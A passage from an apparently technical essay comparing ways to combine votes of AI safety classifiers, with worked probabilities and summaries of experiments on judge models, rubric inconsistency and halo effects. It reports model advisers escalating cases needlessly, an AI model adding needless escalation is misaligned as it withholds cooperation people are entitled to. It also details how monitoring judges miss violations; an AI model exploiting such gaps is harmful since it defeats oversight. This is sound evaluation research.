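Path-by-path voting can be a useful compromise between verdict voting and sub-judgment voting. With eleven voters of competence 0.75, it approves 77.8% of safe items, compared with 66.5% for verdict voting, and the false approval rate rises only from 0.84% to 1.05%. Sub-judgment voting approves 93.3% of safe items but also 3.3% of those that fail one check. At this size and competence, path-by-path voting is the best of the three if the left-hand side of the formula is between about 7 and 55. But few panels of language models have eleven members, and with three or five, path-by-path voting adds nothing to the other two rules.

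The competence of the voters matters more than their number. To approve at least 95% of safe items under sub-judgment voting, a panel needs 95 voters of competence 0.6, 9 of competence 0.8, or 5 of competence 0.9.

One assumption deserves more suspicion than the rest when the voters are safety classifiers. The model gives a voter the same chance of recognising a violation as of clearing an innocent reply, and real classifiers often do much better at one than at the other. Alabert and Farré mention this among the conditions that one could relax. For three classifiers the change is easy to work out. Let $s$ be the probability that a classifier clears a check that the reply passes, and $r$ the probability that it flags a check that the reply fails. The right-hand side of the break-even formula becomes

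$$\frac{s^2(1-s)}{r(1-r)^2}$$

If $s$ and $r$ are both 0.8, this is 4, as before. If the classifiers clear 99% of innocent replies but catch only 60% of violations, it drops to about 0.1. With 1% of replies unsafe, verdict voting is then the better choice once a false approval is about ten times as bad as a false refusal. The advice is nearly reversed because, as noted earlier, a single flag from such classifiers is good evidence of a violation.

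Even so, the developer would gain little by switching. These classifiers let through 35.2% of replies with private data under sub-judgment voting and 34.6% under verdict voting. They miss too many violations, and neither procedure corrects for that while it requires a majority. The two error rates are worth measuring separately on each check before using the formula. Shared errors also distort the result, since a second classifier that makes the same mistakes adds less evidence than the formula assumes.

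### Long lists of checks

Real policies usually have more than two checks, and each added check makes verdict voting stricter because a classifier votes to send a safe reply only if it answers every question correctly. When errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right is the product of the chances for each step. Aksu (2026) calls this the serial law in *Odds Law*. A classifier with a competence of 0.9 gets all ten questions right with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349.

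The following table gives the results for three such classifiers. The last column assumes that unsafe replies fail one check, and gives the value that $C \cdot u/(1-u)$ must exceed for verdict voting to have the lower expected loss.

| Checks | Safe replies sent: sub-judgment voting | Safe replies sent: verdict voting | Replies failing one check sent: sub-judgment voting | Replies failing one check sent: verdict voting | Break-even value |
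|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 90.5% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 9 |
| 5 | 86.8% | 63.4% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 18 |
| 10 | 75.3% | 28.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 27 |
| 20 | 56.7% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 0.05% | 33 |

With ten checks, verdict voting removes four fifths of the false approvals, but it blocks 72% of the safe replies, which is too many for almost any product. A single classifier applying the rule to its own answers would send 34.9% of safe replies, while the vote of three sends only 28%. Voting does worse than a single member whenever the voters are right less than half the time.

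If the panel grows from three classifiers to eleven, the share of safe replies that are sent falls from 28.0% to 14.6% under verdict voting but rises from 75.3% to 99.7% under sub-judgment voting. Miyashita proves that, as the panel grows, the probability of a correct verdict under sub-judgment voting approaches one whenever competence on each question is above one half. Under a rule that requires $k$ checks to pass, the same holds for verdict voting only if $\theta^k$ is also above one half.

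### How often the two procedures disagree

List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how likely the dilemma is for panels of different sizes under the same independence assumptions. When P and Q are both true, the probability approaches 1 as the panel grows if competence is between 0.5 and $\sqrt{0.5}$ (about 0.707), and approaches 0 if competence is higher than that.

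The threshold arises because each voter derives a verdict from its own judgments on P and Q. In a very large panel, the share of voters who accept both is close to $\theta^2$. If $\theta$ is above one half but $\theta^2$ is below it, majorities accept P and Q separately, but most voters reject the conclusion. For $k$ checks the threshold is $0.5^{1/k}$, which is 0.794 for three checks, 0.871 for five and 0.933 for ten. A competence of 0.9 is well above the threshold for two checks but below it for ten, which is why adding classifiers hurt verdict voting in the ten-check example.

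These limits describe large panels and can mislead about small ones. For a safe reply and two checks, the probabilities are as follows.

| Competence | 3 classifiers | 11 classifiers | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12.4% | 40.2% | approaches 100% |
| 0.8 | 9.8% | 14.3% | approaches 0% |
| 0.9 | 3.9% | 0.8% | approaches 0% |

At a competence of 0.8, the dilemma becomes more common before it becomes rare as the panel grows. Small differences in the voters have a much greater effect on large panels than on small ones. In one of List's comparisons, each voter accepts both propositions with probability 0.49 or 0.51. With three voters, the probability of a dilemma is about 12% either way, but with 1,501 voters it is 78% at 0.49 and 22% at 0.51.

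If at least one of P and Q is false, the probability of a dilemma approaches 0 as the number of classifiers grows, for any competence above one half. In the model, disagreement between the procedures is therefore a sign that the reply is safe. With three classifiers of competence 0.8, disagreement is four times as likely on a safe reply as on one that fails a single check.

List warns that the results depend heavily on each voter's answers to P and Q being independent. If every voter is right about P exactly when right about Q, the two procedures always agree. A model that judges both questions together, based on an overall impression of the reply, may be closer to this case than to independence, which would make the dilemma rarer than the table suggests.

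List's evidence from outside the model is an anecdote about a 1990 referendum in which Californians voted on three related environmental propositions. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker found that fewer than 6% of sampled voters supported the winning combination, which accepted two propositions and rejected the third. A separate vote on that combination would presumably have failed.

Kopecky and Betz (2024), in *Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups*, dropped the assumption that everyone is equally competent and looked at how opinions are distributed. They simulated groups of 51 agents who voted on 20 propositions linked by a randomly generated set of arguments. Each agent's opinions were consistent with all of the arguments, and Kopecky and Betz checked whether the majority answers were too. They ran over 10,000 simulations with varying diversity, measured by the chance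 that two agents drawn at random belong to different clusters of opinion. They ran about as many with varying polarisation, which is highest when a group splits into two opposed camps.

| Value of the measure | Consistent majorities, by diversity | Consistent majorities, by polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 95% | 92% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 82% | 28% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 44% | 30% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 29% | 79% |

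Diverse groups contradicted themselves most of the time, while strongly polarised groups seldom did. Kopecky and Betz explain this by the size of the clusters. A large cluster of like-minded agents settles the majority answer on many propositions, and those answers are consistent because each member is. A diverse group has no such cluster, so a different coalition can win each vote. Adding arguments made contradictions in the most diverse groups more frequent, as long as the arguments still left room for several views.

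A panel of three to seven classifiers applying a short policy is much simpler than 51 agents and 20 propositions, so the percentages won't carry over, but the mechanism should. Developers mix different models in a panel so that their errors will differ, but this variety also makes it more likely that a different majority will form on each check. The choice of procedure should therefore matter more often with a varied panel. That isn't a reason to use a uniform panel, whose members can't correct one another's mistakes.

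### The right verdict and the right reasons

Every calculation so far counts a block as correct if the reply was unsafe, whatever the panel thought was wrong with it. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, distinguish between wanting the right verdict and wanting the right verdict for the right reasons, with no mistake on any of the questions behind it. Their example is a university department voting on whether a candidate for tenure is good enough at both teaching and research. If the candidate is a fine teacher but a weak researcher, a department that denies tenure for bad teaching has reached the right verdict for the wrong reason.

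For a reply that contains private data and nothing else wrong, three classifiers of competence 0.8 reach the right verdict 90.7% of the time under sub-judgment voting. That figure has three parts:

- In 80.3% of cases the panel finds the private data and nothing else.
- In 9.3% it finds the private data but also sees dangerous instructions that aren't there.
- In 1.1% it misses the private data and blocks the reply solely for the imaginary instructions.

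Verdict voting blocks the same reply more often, 93.1% of the time, but a majority of the classifiers gets both answers right in only 70.5% of cases.

Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that voting on sub-judgments is always at least as likely as voting on the conclusion to be right for the right reasons. If a single majority is right about both P and Q, then a majority is right about P and a majority is right about Q. The reverse doesn't hold, because the two majorities can consist of different voters. The proof holds whichever answers are true.

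If only the verdict counts, the result is mixed. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that sub-judgment voting is right more often in most situations, but that verdict voting does better with few voters, low competence and a low chance $q$ that an item passes any given check. Its advantage comes from lucky errors. A voter who misjudges both the teaching and the research of the weak researcher still votes the right way, and luck of that sort is available only when the correct answer is no. For three voters, with passes on the two checks independent of each other, sub-judgment voting gives more correct verdicts when

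$$\frac{q\,\theta}{(1-q)(1-\theta)} > 1+\sqrt{2} \approx 2.41$$

At a competence of 0.8, this means that more than about 38% of items must pass each check. Nearly all of an ordinary assistant's replies do, so sub-judgment voting would make fewer errors in total, and the only reason to prefer verdict voting would be that false approvals do more harm than false rejections. Verdict voting could make fewer errors on replies that another filter has already marked as suspicious, where $q$ may be low.

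Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, argue that Bovens and Rabinowicz tested verdict voting on reasons unfairly. The test required more than half of the voters to share the same complete set of answers, and it counted the lack of such a majority as a failure. Hartmann and Sprenger instead adopt whichever complete set of answers has the most supporters. In their model, sub-judgment voting still judges the whole situation correctly more reliably than this alternative.

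They also ask when the reasons for a decision matter. In one of their examples, a city council rejects a new harbour because it expects the project to lose money. The harbour would have been profitable, but it would also have damaged a marine reserve, so the refusal was right and the mistake did no harm. Reasons matter more when someone can contest the decision, as when a job applicant rejected on false grounds appeals, or when a mistaken explanation damages the reputation of whoever gave it. For example, a journal referee who recommends rejecting a bad paper because of a flaw it doesn't have may lose the editor's trust.

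Both situations arise with an AI assistant. If the pipeline silently replaces an unsafe reply with a standard refusal, a wrong reason doesn't affect the user. It does matter if the assistant tells a user that a harmless question about cleaning products called for dangerous instructions, when the real problem was a phone number in the draft. The user may appeal, and a reviewer who checks only the stated reason will release the reply with the phone number still in it. The reason matters most when it determines what the pipeline does next, such as deleting private data and sending the rest of the reply. A majority for "block" isn't enough for that, because it doesn't identify private data as the problem.

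## What comparisons on real models have found

The error rates so far assume equally competent classifiers that err independently. A researcher could check them on real models by recording every panel member's answer to every question and combining the same answers both ways. Several published experiments come close to this, but each also changes something besides the level of the vote.

### Agreement on steps and agreement on answers

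Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer who asks several models the same question can count their answers or look at which reasoning steps they share. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared these two approaches. Four small open models each answered every question three times, which produced twelve written chains of reasoning, called traces, for each question. A larger model broke each trace into steps and noted which steps supported which. The system then merged steps that made the same claim, combining the twelve traces into a single graph.

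Each step in the graph has a weight. If a share $\alpha(c)$ of the traces contain step $c$, its weight is

$$W(c) = \alpha(c)\,\max_{h}\,\varphi(h)$$

where $h$ runs over the different sets of premises that the traces gave for the step, and $\varphi(h)$ is the average weight of the premises in a set. A plain fact has no premises, so its weight is simply $\alpha(c)$. If 8 of 12 traces contain a step and its best set of premises averages 0.5, the step has a weight of 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.33. The answer with the greatest weight wins.

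The test covered 1,619 questions on law, science, medicine, logic and short stories, each run three times. The graph method got 69.4% right, and a majority vote of the same twelve answers got 69.0%. In 4,857 trials, the graph method corrected the vote 110 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 91 times, a net gain of 19. Tied votes account for the whole gain. On the 257 ties, the graph method was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a random choice between the tied answers, a difference of about 22 answers. The graph method almost never overturned a large majority, because an answer's weight still depends on how many traces reach it. It used about four times as many tokens as the vote, and it did slightly worse than the vote when a weaker model extracted the steps.

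In one benchmark, models must judge whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises. When the correct answer was "uncertain", the graph fixed a wrong vote once and overturned a correct one nine times. Parulekar and colleagues suggest that models reach "uncertain" through many different arguments, so their steps seldom merge and the answer gets little weight. A safety panel would have the same problem if all its members voted to block a reply but each had a different objection.

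The graph can also give a right answer with a wrong explanation. One medical question described a newborn with a defect in the abdominal wall and asked for the most likely heart finding. The vote went 7 to 5 for the wrong answer, while the graph chose the right one. But in one step of its explanation, found in six traces, the defect was an omphalocele, while in the conclusion it was gastroschisis, a different condition. Parulekar and colleagues acknowledge that an error shared by several models gains weight just as genuine agreement does.

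The graph was more useful for inspecting the reasoning. Eighteen graduate students identified the main point and the point of disagreement about equally well from the graph and from the twelve traces with a vote tally. They took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graph and 5.1 with the traces, and 14 of them preferred the graph.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that uses a separate model, the auditor, to settle disputed reasoning steps instead of counting votes. AgentAuditor arranges the traces in a tree that branches where they differ. At each branching point, the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the branch with the better evidence. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on examples chosen to stop it from simply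 following the more popular branch.

AgentAuditor scored about 3.2 percentage points higher than majority voting on average, in tests on mathematics and general knowledge that used Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four ways of organising the agents. A judge model that read the agents' traces in full did no better than the vote. When the agents debated before answering, for example, the vote averaged 56.3%, the full-trace judge 55.9% and AgentAuditor 59.9%. The auditor's training may explain part of its lead over the judge, and its narrower focus may explain the rest.

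The next table separates questions the majority answered correctly from those the majority got wrong but at least one agent got right. GSM8K consists of school word problems and AMC of competition problems.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, majority wrong | AMC, majority right | AMC, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge reading full traces | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
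| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

On GSM8K, the auditor overturns 2.7% of right majorities and corrects 65.4% of wrong ones. It therefore helps on balance only if there are fewer than about 24 right majorities for each wrong one that can be corrected. On AMC, the limit is about 10. Stronger models leave fewer wrong majorities to correct, and the gains on GSM8K fell from 3.3–4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.4–0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

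A safety pipeline could borrow the idea by sending only disputed checks to a further judge, together with the passage that one classifier flagged. These results don't show how well that would work, because the benchmarks all have answers that a researcher can look up. Yang and colleagues note that the auditor also can't help when every agent makes the same mistake.

Neither experiment strictly tests sub-judgment voting, because the models chose their own steps. If a trace never mentions private data, the model may not have checked for it, whereas a classifier that answers "no" to a fixed question about private data has at least given a judgment on it.

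### Four set questions and a fixed rule

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, used predetermined questions and a fixed rule. Their data came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters reply with one of four labels: the poster is at fault, the poster is not at fault, nobody is, or everybody is. GPT-5.1 read the comments and recorded whether each one implied that the poster had caused harm, intended harm, shown empathy or apologised.

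The model also scored each comment from 1 to 5 on five qualities of argument. For the questions about harm and intent, a comment's weight was

$$(\text{justification} + \text{deliberation}) \times \text{freedom from bias}$$

and a similar formula, with ethical principle and fairness in the brackets, gave its weight on empathy and apology. The weights range from 2 to 50, so one excellent comment can outweigh 24 of the worst.

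A program called Z3, which finds the best solution to a set of logical constraints, then chose the four answers that went against the least total weight of comments. Every constraint concerned a single question, and nothing tied the questions together. The solver's choice is therefore the same as a weighted majority vote on each question separately. A fixed rule turned the four answers into a verdict:

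| Harm? | Intent? | Empathy or apology? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | poster not at fault |
| yes | yes | either | poster at fault |
| yes | no | yes | nobody at fault |
| yes | no | no | everybody at fault |

The solver's verdict differed from the forum's label on 372 of 600 posts (62%). Human reviewers who saw neither the forum's label nor the solver's answers agreed with the solver's verdict on 86% of a sample of 50 posts.

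The 62% does not measure how often discursive dilemmas occur. Munir and colleagues compared a weighted vote of many comments with the forum's label, which comes from the single highest-scoring comment. They also chose posts on which commenters were sharply divided. Some of the changes must come from the weights, and some may come from errors in reading the comments, since human checkers fully accepted the model's reading of only 81% of a sample of 400.

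Most of the changed verdicts went from "not at fault" to "at fault". Munir and colleagues attribute this to careful commenters noticing what posters leave out, and to the method being less influenced by popular opinion. The decision rule may also contribute. A poster is at fault only if there was both harm and intent, so sub-judgment voting leans towards "at fault", as it did towards blocking under the rule about topic and intent. If three commenters of equal weight find deliberate harm, accidental harm and a deliberate but harmless act, respectively, harm and intent each win 2 to 1, so the verdict is "at fault" even though only the first commenter found both.

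The same data could show how often this happened. A researcher would apply the rule to each comment's own four answers, take a weighted vote on the resulting verdicts, and compare the results with the solver's verdicts. Munir and colleagues compared the solver only with the forum's label, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of voting on sub-judgments instead of verdicts from the effect of the weights.

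### Splitting a judgment without a panel

Voting on separate questions can work only if the right answers to those questions add up to the right overall judgment. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested whether this holds for rubrics used to judge legal writing. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write intermediate, good and excellent answers to 30 legal tasks. Fifty-one lawyers then assessed the answers. On some tasks they scored each answer against a rubric written by legal experts, and on others they chose the better of two answers.

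Direct comparison identified the better answer 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores ranked it higher in 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half, which is little better than chance. Comparison was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment versus 4.7. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested as judges showed the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the better answer 89.0% of the time by comparison and 46.5% by rubric.

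The gap widened when Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task and ranked the three quality levels. On a scale where 1 means the intended order and 0 means no relation to it, comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubric scores averaged 0.150. Pooling helps comparisons, as Condorcet's theorem would suggest, but if a rubric's average scores rank the levels in the wrong order, adding more lawyers would only make that wrong ranking more certain.

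Part of the trouble lay in the criteria. When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality on one positive criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the way the rubric added up its criteria did further damage:

| Quality level | Points awarded | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
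| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The points awarded rise with quality, but deductions rise faster among the best answers, so excellent answers score lowest. Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks on which excellent work outscored intermediate work from 37% to 83%. A majority vote on each criterion might not have helped, because the decision rule was partly at fault.

The advantage of comparison is less certain than these figures suggest, because the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues had lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after replacing the weaker answer with a version longer than the excellent one. The lawyers then preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. Under a simple model, about two thirds of the excellent answer's original advantage is associated with length. Some of that may be legitimate, since a longer legal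 answer can cover more, and the rewritten answers may have improved in other ways.

For a safety pipeline, the experiment is a warning about rubrics, but it didn't test panel voting. Each lawyer's criterion scores went into that lawyer's own total, and no panel voted on a criterion. The lawyers also rarely assessed the same version of an answer. Besides splitting the question, a rubric scores one answer by itself, while a comparison needs two, and a classifier that must decide whether to send a reply has only that reply to judge. Having the lawyers give each answer a single overall pass or fail would have come closer to testing sub-judgments against verdicts, though it would still have involved one judge at a time.

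### Specialists who each take one question

A developer can also give each question to a different judge. Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) tried this in *DiscernBench* on 2,400 cases based on accident reports and similar records. In each case someone makes a request at work, such as a chief pilot telling a colleague to fly passengers at night, and the model must cooperate, refuse, or escalate to a higher authority. The right answer in this example is to refuse, because the colleague hasn't done the required night training on that aircraft.

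Eight models, the strongest of them Gemini 2.5 Pro, were each tested in three arrangements. In the last, a policy specialist looked for broken rules, another specialist looked for hidden harm, and a third checked whether the decision needed higher approval. Each also recommended an action. If they disagreed, each was shown the others' answers and could revise its own. A final model then used their advice to make the decision.

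| Arrangement | Accuracy | Needless escalation |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides directly | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| One model answers all three questions first | 59.9% | 15.8% |
| Three specialists advise a final model | 55.5% | 28.3% |

The needless escalation rate is the share of cases calling for cooperation or refusal that the model escalated instead. It rose to 28.3% even though the prompt told the final model not to escalate merely because the specialists disagreed. When Sheshanarayana and Magar removed the specialist on higher approval, the rate fell in all three models they tried this on, including from 41.9% to 22.7% for Phi-4.

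Sheshanarayana and Magar also compared the final model's decision with a simple majority of the three recommendations. The next table covers only cases in which the specialists still disagreed. The majority's accuracy is calculated from the final model's accuracy and the reported difference between the two.

| Model | Cases with disagreement | Final model correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
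| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.7% | 56.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.7% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84.1% | 41.9% | 38.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 66.2% | 45.7% | 43.3% |
| Phi-4 | 58.6% | 44.2% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 42.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.7% | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.3% | 69.9% | 27.6% |

The final model was more accurate than the majority vote in every row, though the difference was small for several models. For most models, the majority vote made fewer needless escalations, so a developer who mainly wants to avoid them might still prefer it.

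With three possible actions, the specialists can each recommend a different one, leaving no majority. Sheshanarayana and Magar settled such cases with a fixed tie rule, so the majority's accuracy depends partly on that rule. A working pipeline also needs a default for these cases. Escalating them would undo some of the reduction in escalations that made the majority attractive.

Majority voting is an odd way to combine specialists, because Condorcet's argument applies to voters who all answer the same question. If a request breaks a rule but causes no hidden harm and needs no higher approval, the specialists that check for harm and approval can both correctly find nothing wrong. If they then recommend cooperation, they outvote the only specialist that found the problem. For the assistant, this would be like a privacy classifier and a defamation classifier overruling the classifier that found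 dangerous instructions.

It can therefore be right to follow a lone specialist's warning, but the final models varied widely in how much weight they gave such warnings. When one specialist disagreed with the other two, Mistral Small followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8% of the time and a lone recommendation to cooperate 0.2% of the time. Qwen 2.5 7B followed 89.6% of lone refusals, while Llama 3.2 3B followed 80.5% of lone recommendations to cooperate. The choice of final model is in effect an unwritten decision rule. A developer could instead write the rule down and apply it in code to the specialists' findings. This comparison doesn't show how well that would work, because it used a majority vote on the specialists' recommendations.

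People did far better than the models when they judged each case as a whole. In a check of 600 cases, the majority verdict of three human annotators matched the correct label in 96.0% of cases and escalated needlessly in 0.5%. Voting on verdicts works well for voters this competent, but the best single model was right only 73.2% of the time.

### How often the dilemma occurs

None of these five experiments measured how often sub-judgment voting and verdict voting disagree on the same votes, and most lacked the data to do so. Each *DiscernBench* specialist answered only one of the three questions, so none has a derived verdict. The lawyers rarely assessed the same text, and the reasoning traces have no common list of questions. Only the forum comments would allow the comparison, because each has an answer to all four questions.

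The experiments are more useful for testing particular assumptions than for measuring a safety panel's error rates. They show that models can agree on a wrong step, that a rubric can rank good work below mediocre work, and that a model asked to merge advice from three advisers may ignore two of them. None of the experiments had several classifiers answer the same safety checks about the same replies, so they can't replace the panel's theoretical error rates with measured ones.

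A developer can still calculate the maximum frequency of the dilemma from figures that are easier to get. With three classifiers and the two checks P and Q, the dilemma requires a 2 to 1 vote on both checks, so it can't be more common than the rarer of the two splits. If the panel splits on P for 5% of replies and on Q for 3%, the dilemma affects at most 3%. If the two splits occurred independently, only 0.15% of replies would split the panel on both checks, and the dilemma would be rarer still. The true figure depends on how often the same replies split the panel on both dangerous instructions and private data, which a developer can't work out from the separate disagreement rates.

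## Asking one question at a time or all at once

In the theory, verdict voting counts derived verdicts, which follow from each voter's own sub-judgments. The theory assumes that voters are logically consistent, so no judge finds that there was no contract and still holds the defendant liable. This assumption may not hold for judge models. If one prompt asks whether a reply contains private data and another asks whether the reply may be sent, the model works out each answer separately. The answer to the second prompt is an asked verdict, and it can contradict the derived verdict.

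This removes a guarantee. Under "send only if both checks pass", a vote on derived verdicts never sends a reply that sub-judgment voting blocks, but a vote on asked verdicts can:

| | P: no dangerous instructions | Q: no private data | Derived verdict | Asked verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | yes | no | block | send |
| Classifier 2 | yes | no | block | send |
| Classifier 3 | yes | no | block | block |
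| Majority | yes | no | block | send |

All three classifiers find the private data when asked about it. Two of them still answer "send" to the overall question, so the reply is sent by a vote of 2 to 1.

### Judging 57 rules separately and together

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, by Michel Liao, Nimra Nadeem, Luxi He and Peter Henderson, measured how often judge models contradict themselves in this way. Six judge models assessed 500 scenarios, each consisting of a user's prompt and an AI reply. The rules were 57 short headings, from "Be warm" to "Protect people's privacy", taken from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, Liao and colleagues asked it every question five times and averaged the results.

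The judge says whether the reply violates a rule, and its answer counts as 1 for "yes", ½ for "unsure" and 0 for "no". Let $Y_{c_i}(s)$ be the answer on rule $c_i$ for scenario $s$, and let $Y_C(s)$ be the answer on the whole list $C$. The judge is inconsistent on that scenario if

$$Y_C(s) \neq \max_{c_i \in C} Y_{c_i}(s)$$

The right-hand side is the derived verdict under "block if any rule is broken". It equals 1 if any rule gets a "yes" and 0 otherwise.

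Liao and colleagues collected the judge's answers on individual rules in two ways. In a separate call, the prompt contained one rule and any other rules it referred to. In a same-call judgment, the prompt contained the whole list of rules, and the judge wrote an answer for each one before giving its overall verdict.

In one scenario, a parent asks whether it is safe to give melatonin to a 10-year-old who won't sleep. The AI replies that it generally is, gives a typical dose, and says that in the parent's place it would probably try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violations of any rule when given all 57. In the 57-rule run, it noted the missing safety disclaimer in its reasoning but treated it as minor.

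The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of scenarios when given two randomly chosen rules, and on 40–80% when given all 57. They were almost always more lenient with the full list.

Part of the growth occurs because a longer list gives more chances for at least one answer to differ. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of innocent replies on each rule, independently, its separate calls would produce at least one flag on 2% of innocent replies with two rules and on 44% with 57. Liao and colleagues showed that random variation between runs isn't the main cause. Repeated runs of the same prompt disagreed at a low and fairly constant rate, and using the median answer of the five runs gave almost the same curve. However, this check doesn't rule out false flags that the judge repeats on every run.

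The comparison of single rules is therefore better evidence of leniency. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when judged as part of the full list, and nearly all of these rates were lower. Many of the largest drops were for style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational". But all six judges were also less likely to find a violation of the rule against pursuing objectives other than those the model was given. Voting wouldn't have corrected this, because all the judges shifted in the same direction.

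### What changes when the questions share a prompt

Liao and colleagues found that the judges were inconsistent because their answers on individual rules changed, not because they combined those answers badly. The overall verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the answers on each rule from the same call.

A developer who asks for a full checklist in one prompt may see in the logs that the verdict follows from the checklist and conclude that the classifier applied every rule. In the melatonin case, the checklist would be consistent with the verdict but would still record no regulated advice. Applying the decision rule in code wouldn't help, because the code would start from the same answers.

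One cause may be that models reason only briefly about each rule when they judge the full list. Gemma-4-31B's reasoning for the full list averaged about 1,600 tokens (short pieces of text), or 28 per rule. In another example, Muse-Glimmer-30B assessed a reply that suggested several ways of signalling to a small aircraft with light, including a laser. Given only the rule about complying with the law, it cited the US ban on pointing lasers at aircraft and found a violation. Given the full list, it mentioned aviation law briefly, wrote "Not necessarily violation" and moved on.

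The other questions in a prompt can also affect an answer directly. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' answers on one criterion at a time with their answers on a whole rubric. On the medical conversations of HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same answer both ways on 88.7% of criteria. Each conversation had up to ten criteria, and all the answers matched in only 36% of conversations. Chance can't explain this much disagreement, since the judges repeated their answers at least 98% of the time when the prompt stayed the same.

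Changes that should make no difference to the scores had large effects. When Yu and colleagues shuffled the criteria in a set of scientific questions, all of Qwen3-14B's scores stayed the same on only 26% of items. When they added criteria from unrelated conversations, all of Qwen3-32B's scores stayed the same on 20%. In one example, a score for comprehension rose from 3 to 4 while a score for factual support fell from 3 to 2. So asking several questions together can have effects other than the lenient shift that Liao and colleagues found.

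A model that answers several questions in one response can draw on its earlier answers when it writes the later ones. Yu and colleagues also measured the model's attention, the weight it places on each part of the preceding text. When Qwen3-14B analyzed the second criterion, about 17% of its attention went to its analysis of the first. Adding criteria creates more pairs that can interact, from one pair with two criteria to 1,596 with 57. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, calls this interaction "criteria entanglement".

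### Halo effects

Psychologists noticed a similar problem in human raters a century ago. In the halo effect, a rater's general impression of a person or a piece of work influences the scores for separate qualities. A teacher who likes an essay's argument may also mark its grammar too generously. Similarly, a polite and well-organised reply from the assistant might get a "yes" on Q even though it contains a phone number, because nothing else about it looks wrong.

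Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in twelve judge models that scored 977 Brazilian exam essays on five skills. A statistical model first removed the effects of essay quality, skill difficulty and each judge's overall severity. Without halo, what remained of a judge's scores should be uncorrelated across skills, but the average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across the judges.

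Sunkavalli then had six of the cheaper judges score each skill in a separate call. The median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Separate calls can't remove the halo effect completely, because the judge still reads the whole essay each time.

Human raters aren't clearly less prone to halo than models. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the models showed more halo than trained people, but the two groups scored different essays on different scales. When models and people scored the same English essays on the same scales, no model showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question open.

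The dilemma is rarer when a classifier answers P and Q from one overall impression, so asking about them in separate calls could make it more common, even as it makes the sub-judgments more informative.

### Prompting, training and rewriting the rules

Separate calls are expensive, so a cheaper remedy would be to prompt the judge to check the full list more carefully. Liao and colleagues compared three prompts: a plain one that asked only whether the reply broke any rule, one that encouraged the judge to go through the rules one by one, and one that required a written answer for each rule. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each judge's full-list verdict contradicted its separate-call answers.

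| Judge | Plain | Encouraged | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |

Compared with the plain prompt, the forced checklist helped three judges, hurt two and made no difference to Gemma. Even the best combination left a contradiction on 38% of scenarios. Telling the judges which rules outrank which helped three of them and hurt two.

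Training worked better. Liao and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the ones with higher rewards. The reward was the estimated probability that the model's full-list verdict matched the verdict derived from its original answers to separate calls. On held-out scenarios, Gemma's inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of its full-list verdicts but only 3.7% of its answers on single rules. Its reasoning also grew to about 2,200 tokens, which fits the suggestion that it had been reading the list too quickly.

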